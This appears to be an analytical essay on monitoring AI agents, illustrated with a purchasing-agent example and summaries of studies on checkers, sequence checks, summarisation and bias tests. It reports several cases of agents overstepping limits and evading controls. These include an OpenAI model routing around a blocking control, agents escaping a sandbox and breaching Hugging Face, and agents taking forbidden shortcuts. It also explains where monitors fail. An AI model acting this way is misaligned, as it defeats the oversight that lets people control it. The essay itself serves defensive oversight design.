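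Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of such reviewing. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with the coding agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused only six that the checker let through, so the two together would have stopped 943.

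The testers also got worse with repetition, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of such requests, but they reject 39% when the agent presents a whole plan for approval.

Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a decision to ask its users fewer questions. The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee who approves a real payment. They also reviewed every request, while a purchasing reviewer would see only the requests that a check had already flagged. If a third of those were real violations, reviewers might stay more alert. The fall from 17% to 5% is still a strong reason to limit how many flags one person handles in a sitting.

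Reviewers can also defer to the checker instead of the agent. If they upheld every flag in the example, they would cancel 198 lawful orders a month, and some suppliers would lose business as a result. The company could give reviewers the certificate record, the price and the rule, and ask for their own view before showing them the agent's explanation and the checker's verdict. Anthropic similarly keeps its agent's comments away from its checker.

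### What better data and better reviewers can't fix

Per-decision checks often fail because the checker lacks relevant facts, and companies can supply more of them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) built 120 office tasks in which half of the requests broke a company rule in ways that the visible material did not reveal. In one, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and the folder contains a salary document restricted to HR and management. Five recent models went ahead with 90% to 98% of the forbidden requests. A checker that looked only at content was right in 68.8% of cases, compared with 93.0% for one that could consult a database of people, documents and permissions.

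This is good evidence that better data helps, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers, who work at the software company Atlassian, wrote both the database and the tasks, so the database contained the facts the checker needed. Half the cases were violations, so the 93% accuracy is a poor guide to how many flags would be right in a company where violations are rare.

Anthropic had a similar experience when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked its checker with invented cases. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the revised checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

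More data doesn't help if the data is out of date. Suppose a supplier loses its certificate on the 3rd of the month and the company refreshes its copy of the register on the 1st. For four weeks the gate will pass every order to that supplier, and nobody will look into those orders because the verdict will be "comply". Recording the date of the last refresh lets the company treat old entries as undecidable. Checking the live register prevents most of these errors, but a forged or wrongly issued certificate in the register will still pass.

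A stronger checker also can't judge decisions that never reach it. *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's summary of an outside stress test, reports that Anthropic's system let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. The test varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage an action could do. A model did much of the labelling, with some human verification, so the figures are less reliable than Anthropic's own. But they imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never went to the checker, because Anthropic lets routine actions, such as editing files inside a project, skip it. A purchasing team that exempted repeat orders from the certificate lookup would create the same kind of gap.

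Rules that need judgment, such as equal treatment, remain difficult to check no matter how much data is available. A stronger model can't decide for the company what makes two offers equal, though it may apply the company's definition more consistently.

Biased choices with plausible reasons are even harder to detect. Suppose the agent chooses between two certified suppliers, citing faster delivery when it prefers the first and a lower price when it prefers the second. Both orders pass the supplier lookup, and each reason is true and would satisfy a careful reviewer. If the agent gives whichever reason favours suppliers with familiar names, only a comparison across many orders or a paired test can reveal the bias.

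## Checking sequences of actions and running totals

A certificate lookup would stop the $2,800 toner order but not the same purchase split into three orders below $1,000, so the certification rule also needs a sequence check. Kurady and colleagues describe four ways that steps that each pass their own check can add up to a violation, and propose a repair for each. Most of their examples come from commercial insurance, where software prepares an application in stages and a rule determines whether a human underwriter must review it.

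### How compliant steps add up to a violation

The simplest problem is a total that nobody checks, which Kurady and colleagues call a cumulative sum violation. In their example, an agent makes three $90 purchases that each pass a $100 limit but together exceed a $250 daily cap. Software can prevent this by storing the day's total and checking it before each order. After two purchases the total is $180, so the software holds the third order, which would bring it to $270.

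The company also has to decide when a day begins. An agent that spends $240 at ten to midnight and another $240 at ten past has spent $480 in twenty minutes, yet it has not exceeded a cap that resets at midnight. A limit on any 24-hour period would catch this. (The legal ban on structuring likewise covers deposits that a customer spreads over several days.)

Sometimes a check runs too early, and the amount grows afterwards. Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering, though it can happen unintentionally. Suppose an insurer must refer an application to a manager if the customer's losses over the past five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the application passes the check and goes forward for an automatic quote. Then a second document adds a $75,000 claim from the same five years. The total is now $285,000, but the step that records the new claim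 doesn't repeat the check, so the insurer issues a quote without the manager's review.

The company can fix this by repeating the test on the final figure before it commits itself. The purchasing agent needs the same protection. Suppose it prepares a toner order for $950, to which the certification rule doesn't apply. If the supplier then adds $80 for express delivery, the price rises to $1,030 and the order falls under the rule, so the software should run the lookup again whenever the price changes.

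Software can also remove the reasons for a review one by one, which Kurady and colleagues call authority creep. An insurer's rule requires a human review of any application with three or more material exceptions (departures from its guidelines). The software finds four: an expired certificate, a confused address, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in floor area. One step corrects the address, another removes the past loss as a duplicate of a claim already on file, and a third dismisses the discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Only one exception is left, the expired certificate, so nobody reviews the application. Each step was permitted to make its own change, but not to decide whether the application needed a human review.

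To fix this, the step that counts exceptions has to trace the number back to the original evidence and recount under the rule's own definition. Kurady and colleagues distinguish correcting an error, which has one right answer, from making a judgment call, and only judgment calls count towards authority creep. In their example, the address and the duplicate might both be genuine errors. If so, only two exceptions were left after the corrections and the rule did not require a review. The recount can be difficult because whoever does it has to decide whether each exception the software removed was an error correction or a judgment call.

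Finally, repeated summarizing can remove facts that a decision depends on, which Kurady and colleagues call context collapse. In their example, an application contains five important facts, including a past loss of $180,000 that is still under investigation. As successive steps condense the file, the words "under investigation" disappear while the $180,000 remains, and the underwriter eventually receives only one of the five facts. A careful reading of the condensed file supports accepting the application, although the original documents supported a referral.

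The repair here is to keep the original documents and use them to make the decision again before committing. Kurady and colleagues admit that this can cost nearly as much as making the decision without automation.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that summaries can change decisions. Language models condensed 300 quarterly filings from large US companies to about 4% of their length, and other models then judged whether each company's outlook was good, neutral or bad. A simple summary changed the judgment in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7% when the models reread the full text. Caveats, comparisons and similar qualifying facts fell from 25% of the facts in the filings to 9% in the summaries. Restoring the missing qualifiers brought back the original judgment in 37% of the changed cases, while adding the same number of other facts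 did so in 16–19%.

Asking for summaries that kept the details needed to interpret each point reduced the changes from 31.5% to 21.2%. The experiment tested a single, severe summary and no human readers, so it doesn't show how losses build up over several steps. But it suggests that a manager who approves purchases should be able to open the original quote. If the agent shortens "certified until Friday" to "certified", the summary is true, but the manager may approve an order that goes out on Monday, after the certification has expired.

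Kurady and colleagues constructed their cases and report no experiment with the detector they propose. Three of the four authors list addresses at a company, runctrl.ai, and may have a commercial interest in the problem. Readers can still easily verify the sums in the two numerical examples, and a company can search its own workflows for amounts that change after a check.

### Running the check last

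One objection is that the insurer could wait for all the documents and then check the losses once. Kurady and colleagues agree that this works for a single amount, but reply that a final check which uses information from earlier steps is already a sequence check. That is true, but the final check still solves the insurer's problem.

They also argue that when a workflow limits several amounts that become final at different steps, no single point is late enough to check them all. This seems too strong, because their fix recomputes the losses just before the insurer commits itself, and a check at that point could also cover the other amounts if it had access to them.

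Checking only the last action in a sequence can catch a violation too late. Under a daily spending cap, nobody knows at four o'clock whether the agent will place another order at five, and if the check waits until midnight, the money is already spent. A workflow may also commit the company before its final step, for example by paying a deposit.

Moving the check wouldn't help with removed exceptions or lossy summaries either. In both examples the check is already at the end of the process, and it goes wrong because the evidence changed before reaching it.

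### Keeping the total correct

A running total can fail when orders overlap. Suppose the agent has spent $97,000 of its $100,000 daily cap and is preparing two $2,000 orders at the same time. If the software checks both before recording either, it calculates $99,000 each time and passes both, bringing the day's total to $101,000.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, addresses this problem for computing resources. It distinguishes a check, which tests whether an action would fit within the budget, from a reservation, which sets the money or resources aside before the action starts. With reservations, the first toner order would raise the total to $99,000 and the second would no longer fit. Once an order is complete, the software replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost. If a connection fails and nobody can tell whether the order went through, the software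 counts the full reserved amount until better information arrives. It releases the reservation only if the action definitely never started.

How well a running total enforces a budget also depends on when the software records each cost. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their language model budgets, includes tests of a control that records the cost of each call only after the call has finished. Such a control can block later calls but not the one that breaks the budget. A purchasing total based on suppliers' invoices would lag further behind actual spending, since the agent could place hundreds of orders before the first invoice arrived.

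### A long-running model at OpenAI

A running total works when the company can state the limit as a number. Other sequences are harder to judge because the concern is what the actions are leading to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on difficult problems for long periods without supervision. During limited use by employees, the model kept trying to get past restrictions where earlier models had stopped. In one incident, a control blocked an action the model was attempting, and the model got around the control through steps that each looked acceptable.

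OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added trajectory-level monitoring, in which a monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions so far for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. After making these changes, OpenAI restored limited access.

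To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that every action they missed was of low severity. It gives no counts, detection rate or false-alarm rate. The model may also behave differently in a replay, so some of the differences could be due to chance. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

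The incident supports monitoring whole sequences, but it differs from the insurance examples, in which no step is an attempt to evade anything. The model wrote in its comments and its reasoning that it was circumventing a control, so a reviewer who read the comments on a single step might also have caught it.

More specific results came later in the year, after a separate incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from that incident, the system alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than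 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face. In a live incident in September, the system took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The September case is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI already knew about the Hugging Face incident when it strengthened the system. But it is only one case, and OpenAI is reporting on its own product. In both cases, the alert came after the model had left its permitted environment.

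A monitor can respond only as quickly as it runs. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that, for internal coding work and the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI reviews activity at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A purchasing agent that places 330 orders a day around the clock would place about seven in that time. A monitor that runs every half hour could limit the damage from a bad sequence, but enforcing the daily cap still requires a check before every order.

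Some violations in long tasks can be detected without a sequence check. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could complete within their permissions, but added tempting shortcuts that were off limits. For example, an agent drafting an email could search a manager's mailbox for useful background. The most capable models took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs, even though 86% of the tasks had at least one successful run without such a step.

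These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agents, so they don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Cao and colleagues detected the violations by comparing each action with a list of forbidden ones, so a per-decision check with the same list could have blocked those actions one at a time.

### Skipped and misordered steps

If the agent places a large order and gets the manager's approval an hour later, an audit that checks only whether both records exist would pass the purchase.

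A gate on the order could check for the approval, but gates can't enforce some steps. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives two examples from a phone company's customer service. An agent that helps a customer fix a connection has to diagnose the fault, suggest a change and confirm that it worked. The customer makes the changes on their own phone, so the agent may never take an action that triggers a gate. The agent also has to verify that a bill has been paid before telling the customer so, and a gate that runs before the payment can't enforce that later check.

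Kang and colleagues prove that to guarantee an agent follows a procedure, even a perfect checker must run before every action that could be the agent's first departure from it. A later check may detect the departure and block what follows, but it can't undo a step already taken out of order.

PolicyGuide turns a company's written rules into a flowchart. A separate language model tracks how far each customer request has progressed. Before the agent replies to the customer, the model gives the agent the next required step. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software intercepts the attempt.

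The researchers tested PolicyGuide on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, using OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker. They compared it with an unaided agent and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system that reads the whole conversation but runs only when the agent tries to change a record. Each system attempted every task four times. On the phone company's tasks, the unaided agent succeeded all four times on 19% of tasks, compared with 20% with PolicyGuard and 61% with PolicyGuide.

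The gains elsewhere were smaller. On the airline's tasks, PolicyGuide raised the share from 46% to 62%, but PolicyGuard reached 58%, and the difference between the two systems could be due to chance. The shop's results improved only from 60% to 61%, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because 54% of the phone company's requirements depended on the order of steps, compared with about 5% of the airline's and 4% of the shop's. A company whose rules mostly concern single purchases should therefore expect less from a system like this.

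These success rates depend on the final result, so they don't show whether the agent followed the procedure. For 40 of the phone company's tasks, two of the researchers independently listed the required steps and their order, then agreed on a final version. The four attempts at each task gave 160 runs per system:

| | Correct final result | Correct result, with every required step in order |
|---|---|---|
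| Unaided agent | 79 | 28 (17.5%) |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 (13.1%) |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 (56.2%) |

PolicyGuard produced more correct results than the unaided agent, but fewer runs that followed the procedure. An auditor checking only the results would have accepted 88 of its runs, but the agent had skipped or misordered a step in 67 of them. PolicyGuide did much better, though 52 of its 142 successful runs broke the procedure.

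Giving the agent the flowchart without an outside checker helped little. On the same 40 tasks, the unaided agent succeeded all four times on 25%, compared with 32.5% for an agent that had the flowchart in its instructions and 67.5% for the full system. With an outside checker that had the written rules but no flowchart, the share was 35%.

PolicyGuide helps an agent comply, so the experiment measured how often the agent followed the rules with help, not how often a monitor detected violations. The customers were simulated, and none of the tasks involved purchasing. The checker added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each task and made tasks take more than five times as long. At those prices, checking 10,000 purchases a month would cost $3,400 to $5,600.

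Its gate would also be too weak for a legal requirement. After intercepting one attempt to change a record, the gate lets further attempts through until the customer's next message. When the researchers forced the agent to retry immediately, every retry succeeded. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking the order of agents' actions, includes a similar setting that blocks a forbidden action once and then allows it. A stricter setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule. For the certification rule, the gate should keep blocking the order until the supplier has a certificate.

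### How sequence checks fail

A sequence check can recompute a total or count only from the evidence the company has kept. If software deletes a supplier warning after marking it as resolved, nobody can later determine whether it should have counted. Kurady and colleagues stress that no detector can fix this afterwards. The software should mark the warning as resolved, record the reason and keep the original, and the agent should not have permission to delete it.

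A check that groups orders by supplier name can miss a split purchase if the company's records list one supplier under several names. Suppose the agent splits the toner purchase into three orders of $933, and the records list the supplier as "Northside Toner" for one, "Northside Office Supplies" for another and "NOS Ltd" for the last. The check would treat these as three unrelated orders below $1,000. Grouping by company registration number would solve this, unless the orders went to separate companies with the same owner. Grouping by name can also raise a false alarm, because the check may add up orders from two unrelated suppliers that share a name.

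Missing log entries can make a running total too low. If the agent orders through a website that doesn't report to the company's system, the software may calculate $96,000 when the agent has spent $103,000. Comparing the total with bank and card records each day would expose the gap, though only after the money was spent. Timestamps from different systems can also conflict. If the approval system recorded an approval at 14:05 and the payment system recorded the payment at 14:03, the agent may have paid too early or one clock may be three minutes off. The check should then report the case as undecidable. Even a complete log of actions may leave out something the agent remembered from an earlier session, such as an employee's instruction to avoid a supplier.

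Errors in reading documents also affect totals. For example, software might count a purchase twice because the order and the invoice have different reference numbers, and then block lawful orders for the rest of the day.

A language model that reviews the sequence may share the agent's misjudgment, for example by also treating two toner orders as unrelated because the cartridges are for different printers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of many models and found that, for nearly every pair, when both models were wrong they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Choosing a reviewer from another developer should therefore help, but it doesn't make the second opinion independent.

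A model may be especially lenient when it reviews its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions such as changes to code. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed planted, unsafe instructions when the code appeared as its own earlier turn. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and letting it reason more did not consistently remove the bias. A company that uses the same model to act and to review should at least start a new conversation for the review.

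A reviewer that scores one reply at a time can also miss a fault that shows only when steps are read together. In one of the food-ordering conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, the reviewer has to compare the allergy with what is already in the cart.

If the records are sound, software can check rules about totals, dates and the order of steps without a model's judgment, for example by adding up the day's spending or comparing two times. A model is then needed only for questions such as whether two orders are related.

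Long sequences also produce more false alarms when a model checks every step. If it wrongly flags 1% of compliant steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of compliant 20-step sequences at least once. Reviewing the whole sequence once avoids this buildup of errors, but the model has to read a much longer record, so the company needs a quick way to choose which records to review in full.

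## Reviewing stored records in bulk

A company that stores its agent's full records soon has more text than its staff can read. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) used records of agents handling email, travel bookings and similar tasks. Half of these records were longer than about 27,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 20,000 words. If the purchasing agent's records were that long, 10,000 purchases a month would produce about 200 million words.

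Reading everything once may not be enough, because rules change. Suppose the company discovers in October that some suppliers' terms renew an order automatically every year, and forbids the agent to accept such terms. The agent has been accepting quotes since January, and the order form has no field for renewal, so somebody has to reread the quotes and emails. The company may also want to reread records to find problems that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

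A language model can condense each record first so there is less to read. Anthropic does this to look for harmful patterns across many records, and Nagarajan and colleagues do it to prepare each record for rules that don't exist yet.

### Anthropic's summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed its method for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* that requests that look harmless individually can do harm together. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with false clicks. A review of everything the user asked for could show which.

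Hierarchical summarisation works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each interaction. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while the summary takes a few hundred tokens to describe what the user wanted and what happened.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that user's activity. The report discusses possible harms and cites typical interactions.
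3. The model assigns the activity to a level of harm, using definitions and examples from Anthropic. These levels determine which reports go to people.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

The instructions list known harms, but they also tell the model to flag anything else clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover.

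Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared a sample of the first-step summaries with the original interactions. Counting summaries with minor deficiencies, they rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues call the user-level reports highly reliable but give no comparable figure. They also measured how well the harm levels matched reviewers' judgments but did not publish the results.

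How much the remaining errors matter depends on the kind of harm. A report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 too inaccurate to judge harm from. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 288, but a user's only harmful request might be among the 12. Reviewers probably wouldn't discover that mistake, because they read the original interactions only when a report looks suspicious.

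Anthropic has continued to use the method. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the method also covers potentially harmful hacking and helps to find misuse that may be visible only across many records, such as automated influence campaigns. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes a similar process for monitoring its own employees' coding agents. One model raises about 10,000 flags a week, a second removes common false alarms, and a "recursive summarization tool" condenses the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full records a week, or one for every 500 original flags.

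The first model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. Anthropic hadn't tested the second and reports no test of the summaries, so the detection rate of the whole process is unknown.

A purchasing team that tried this would have to choose how to group its summaries. Grouping them by employee might show that one manager always demands next-day delivery when only a particular local supplier can provide it. The same purchases might look like ordinary urgent orders if the summaries were grouped by supplier. To find out how often the agent chooses each supplier, the company should count the orders and apply a statistical test, because a count is more reliable than a model's impression of 300 summaries.

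### One factual record for later rules

Anthropic's summariser is given the harms to look for, so it may omit a detail that becomes important only under a later rule. Nagarajan and colleagues do not show the rules to the model that condenses the record. This model, the writer, reads each record once and produces a ledger, a factual account of the agent's actions and their results. It is instructed not to judge whether anything was wrong. The version of the ledger that worked best is a chronological narrative of about 1,100 tokens that is meant to include every recipient, amount and outcome.

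For each new rule, a second model, called the reader, receives the rule and the ledger but not the original record. It gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

The researchers tested this on 900 stored runs from three collections of agent tests. In 300 runs, agents did office and personal tasks, and in half of those the agent also completed a hidden harmful task. The other 600 were customer-service runs for airlines, shops and a phone company. The researchers wrote new rules for these runs and used scripts to determine the correct verdicts from the logs.

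Four of the rules for the office and personal tasks combine several facts. One forbids emailing anyone whose address the user didn't mention. On these four rules, a model with 12 billion parameters reading ledgers achieved an AUC of 0.777, while a larger model with 31 billion parameters reading the full records achieved 0.713.

AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the suspicion scores separate violations from compliant runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation has a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ledger reader would rank about 78 of 100 such pairs correctly, and the larger model about 71.

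A company can't work out from an AUC how many false alarms to expect. The researchers also compared detection rates when each reader could flag at most 10% of compliant runs. The ledger reader caught 60% of the violations and the larger model caught 45%. A model the same size as the ledger reader caught 6% when it read the full records. If the purchasing agent made 100 unlawful purchases among 10,000, a check with the ledger reader's error rates would find 60 and could raise up to 990 false alarms. With that many false alarms, only about 6% of its flags would be right, so the check would be more useful for choosing which records to read than for reaching verdicts.

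Most of the advantage came from the rule about unmentioned email recipients, where the ledger reader scored 0.840 and the larger model 0.630. On a rule that limited total payments to $100, the larger model was slightly ahead. The advantage over the same-size model nearly disappeared when that model had to list the relevant actions before judging the full record. Much of the benefit may therefore come from listing the actions first, which the ledger does once but a model reading the full record has to repeat for every rule.

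### When a ledger saves money

Writing a ledger for one of the office and personal runs cost about 32,000 tokens. Each check then cost about 2,100, compared with about 30,000 for rereading the full record. The approximate totals per run are:

| New rules, checked one at a time | Tokens with a ledger | Tokens with rereading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 60,000 |
| 8 | 49,000 | 241,000 |

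The ledger uses fewer tokens than rereading from the second rule on, and by the eighth it uses about a fifth as many. The saving was smaller for shorter records. On the airline and shop runs, checking seven rules with ledgers took a little under half as many tokens as rereading. On the phone company's runs, the ledger used fewer tokens only from the third rule on.

The comparison assumes that the rules arrive separately. When the researchers checked ten rules in a single reading of calendar-management records, rereading was about as efficient and accurate as using ledgers. A company that already knows its rules can check them together and has little reason to write ledgers for that purpose.

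### What the ledgers left out

If a ledger omits a fact, every later check of that ledger will miss it. On 159 runs in which agents operated a computer, the ledger reader scored 0.770 at spotting sabotage, while a model of the same size that read the full records scored 0.896. Much of the evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which took up most of each record. Adding the state-changing actions and their results to a ledger raised the score to 0.855 but made the ledger almost as long as the full record.

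Ledgers also scored 0.127 lower than the full records on two rules that required a judgment about messages, such as a ban on sending someone's private information to anyone else. The company's new rule on automatic renewal might cause the same difficulty. A ledger could correctly record that the agent accepted a $2,800 quote but leave out the renewal clause on the quote's second page.

On rules that required counting orders or adding up charges in the airline and shop runs, the larger model scored 0.905 with the full records and the ledger reader scored 0.825. But a model of the ledger reader's size scored 0.823 with the full records, so the lower score may come from the smaller model's arithmetic rather than from the ledgers.

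The ledger's format also affects how much detail it keeps. In one case, a version with fixed sections merged ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount needed to check a spending rule. Across 611 actions, the narrative version kept the recipient, amount or file together with the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the fixed sections when the writer had no special training. On rules about single actions, the narrative ledger scored 0.882, while a brief summary of the request and the agent's work scored 0.743. A purchasing company should therefore ask for a separate entry for each purchase, with the supplier, the amount and the person who requested it.

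If the logs already store such details in fields, a script may be able to write the record instead of a model. On the airline and shop runs, a script that listed each action with its identifiers scored 0.963 on rules about single actions, slightly better than the ledgers' 0.938. The comparison favors the script somewhat, because it had access to details that were missing from half of the records the models received. On rules about counts and totals, the script's list was no better than guessing.

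The researchers did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. An agent that described a forbidden purchase as a routine renewal might mislead the writer and, in turn, every reader that relied on the writer's ledger.

### A test where summaries helped less

Hierarchical summarisation looked weaker in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called CUAHarm to study misuse. They gave agents 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, and had language models monitor the runs. In the first version of the paper, the monitors averaged 72% accuracy, and hierarchical summarisation added at most 4 percentage points. In a revised version with newer models, the average was 77% and the gain was up to 13 points.

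"Accuracy" here means the detection rate, the share of harmful tasks that the monitor flagged, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. The study gives no false-alarm rate. The 4-point gain is two more tasks out of 52, with one model monitoring one agent, so it could easily be due to chance.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's. Anthropic's second step is meant for cases like the click farm, where the harm shows only across many interactions, and CUAHarm contains no such cases. Each of its tasks was one run of at most 15 steps, following one instruction. Summarising a run shortens the text, but there are no other interactions by the same user to compare it with.

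Anthropic's 96% and 98% also measure the quality of summaries, and a model can misjudge a run even from an accurate summary, for example when the summary covers only the agent's commands. In one CUAHarm task, an agent copied a user's pictures into an upload folder. A monitor given only the commands rated this harmless. It flagged the run when it was also given the agent's reasoning, which repeated an instruction to transfer the files "stealthily".

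A company choosing a monitoring system would want to know how many harmful users the system finds among thousands of ordinary ones, and how many ordinary users it flags by mistake. Neither Sumers and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report these numbers. Until somebody does, hierarchical summarisation is a reasonable way to find cases that people should read, but a summary with no reported problems is weak evidence that a user or agent did nothing wrong.

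### Choosing what to keep

Storing text is cheap, since ten thousand records of 30,000 tokens each take up about 1.2 gigabytes, although screenshots would need much more. Reading the records costs more than storing them. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, checking one month's purchases against a new rule would cost about $300 using the full records. Using ledgers instead would cost about $20 per check, plus a one-time cost of about $320 to write them.

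Privacy is a better reason to delete records, which may contain employees' messages, suppliers' confidential prices and the names of people on both sides of a negotiation. A company that deletes its records after a year but keeps the ledgers forever still has much of this information. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that ledgers contain personal data and need the same access controls as the originals, and Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to summaries as to full conversations.

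Deleting records immediately makes some patterns impossible to find. Anthropic lets some business customers have their data discarded as soon as its software has analysed it, but on June 9, 2026, it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default, a tamper-proof log records any access, and the data is deleted after 30 days unless it is flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

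Many customers in regulated industries found even this difficult to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, to be released in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use two of these models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, without the 30 days of storage. Under the new system, customers will be able to keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software will check for misuse across sessions and accounts and send any flags to the customer. Customers will pay their cloud provider for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they will also need staff to handle the alerts.

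Thirty days may be enough to catch misuse in progress, but it wouldn't help with a rule adopted in October about orders placed since January. For the purchasing agent, the company could keep different material for different periods:

- It could keep the order data, certificate status and original quotes for as long as its lawyers and auditors require, since these contain most of the facts that decide whether an order was lawful.
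- It could keep the full record of the agent's messages and actions for a fixed period, long enough to cover its regular reviews and most complaints from suppliers.
- It could write a ledger before deleting each full record, and delete the ledger too when the personal data in it is no longer needed.

While the full records are still on file, the company can wait until a new rule arrives to write ledgers. Using ledgers for that first rule would cost about 13% more than rereading the records, but every later rule would be much cheaper to check. Once the originals are gone, if a ledger doesn't mention renewal terms, the company can't check the order against a rule about them.

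The easiest first check for the renewal rule itself is to search the original quotes, if the company has kept them, for words such as "renew". A model can then read the matching quotes, along with a sample of the rest in case some suppliers used different wording. Before the company cancels a contract or accuses anyone, a person should read the full record, as Nagarajan and colleagues recommend for any decision with serious consequences.

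## Testing many choices for favouritism

Favouritism between equal offers may show only in the totals, so someone could read the full record of every order and still not know whether the purchasing agent follows the equal-treatment rule.

Suppose suppliers A and B made equal offers for paper 400 times last year, and the agent chose A 224 times and B 176 times. An agent with no preference would choose A about 200 times, but rarely exactly 200, just as 400 tosses of a fair coin rarely produce exactly 200 heads. The standard deviation, which measures how far such counts typically fall from their average, is √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The agent's count is therefore 2.4 standard deviations above the average (z = 2.4). An agent with no preference would choose A a number of times at least that far from 200, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and 0.016 is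 below the conventional limit of 0.05.

The company therefore has some evidence that the agent prefers A, but it can't identify any single order as wrong. The likelihood that the agent is biased also depends on how common such preferences are, much as the share of flags that are right depends on the base rate, so the p-value doesn't mean that bias is 98.4% likely. The agent chose A in 56% of ties, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 61%.

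The calculation also treats every choice as independent. Suppose the agent orders paper in batches of four and sends each batch to a single supplier. The company then has 100 independent choices instead of 400, the standard deviation rises to 20 orders, and an agent with no preference would produce a split this uneven about 23% of the time.

### Testing 20 pairs of suppliers

A company with many suppliers will want to test more than one pair. If it tests 20 pairs and the agent has no preference in any of them, there is a 28% chance that one or more pairs will have a split at least as uneven as 224 to 176. The chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. So if someone picked A and B because they had the most uneven split of the 20, the result is weak evidence of favouritism.

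The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 20 pairs, the limit becomes 0.25%, and the agent would have to choose A at least 231 times out of 400 to be flagged for favouring A.

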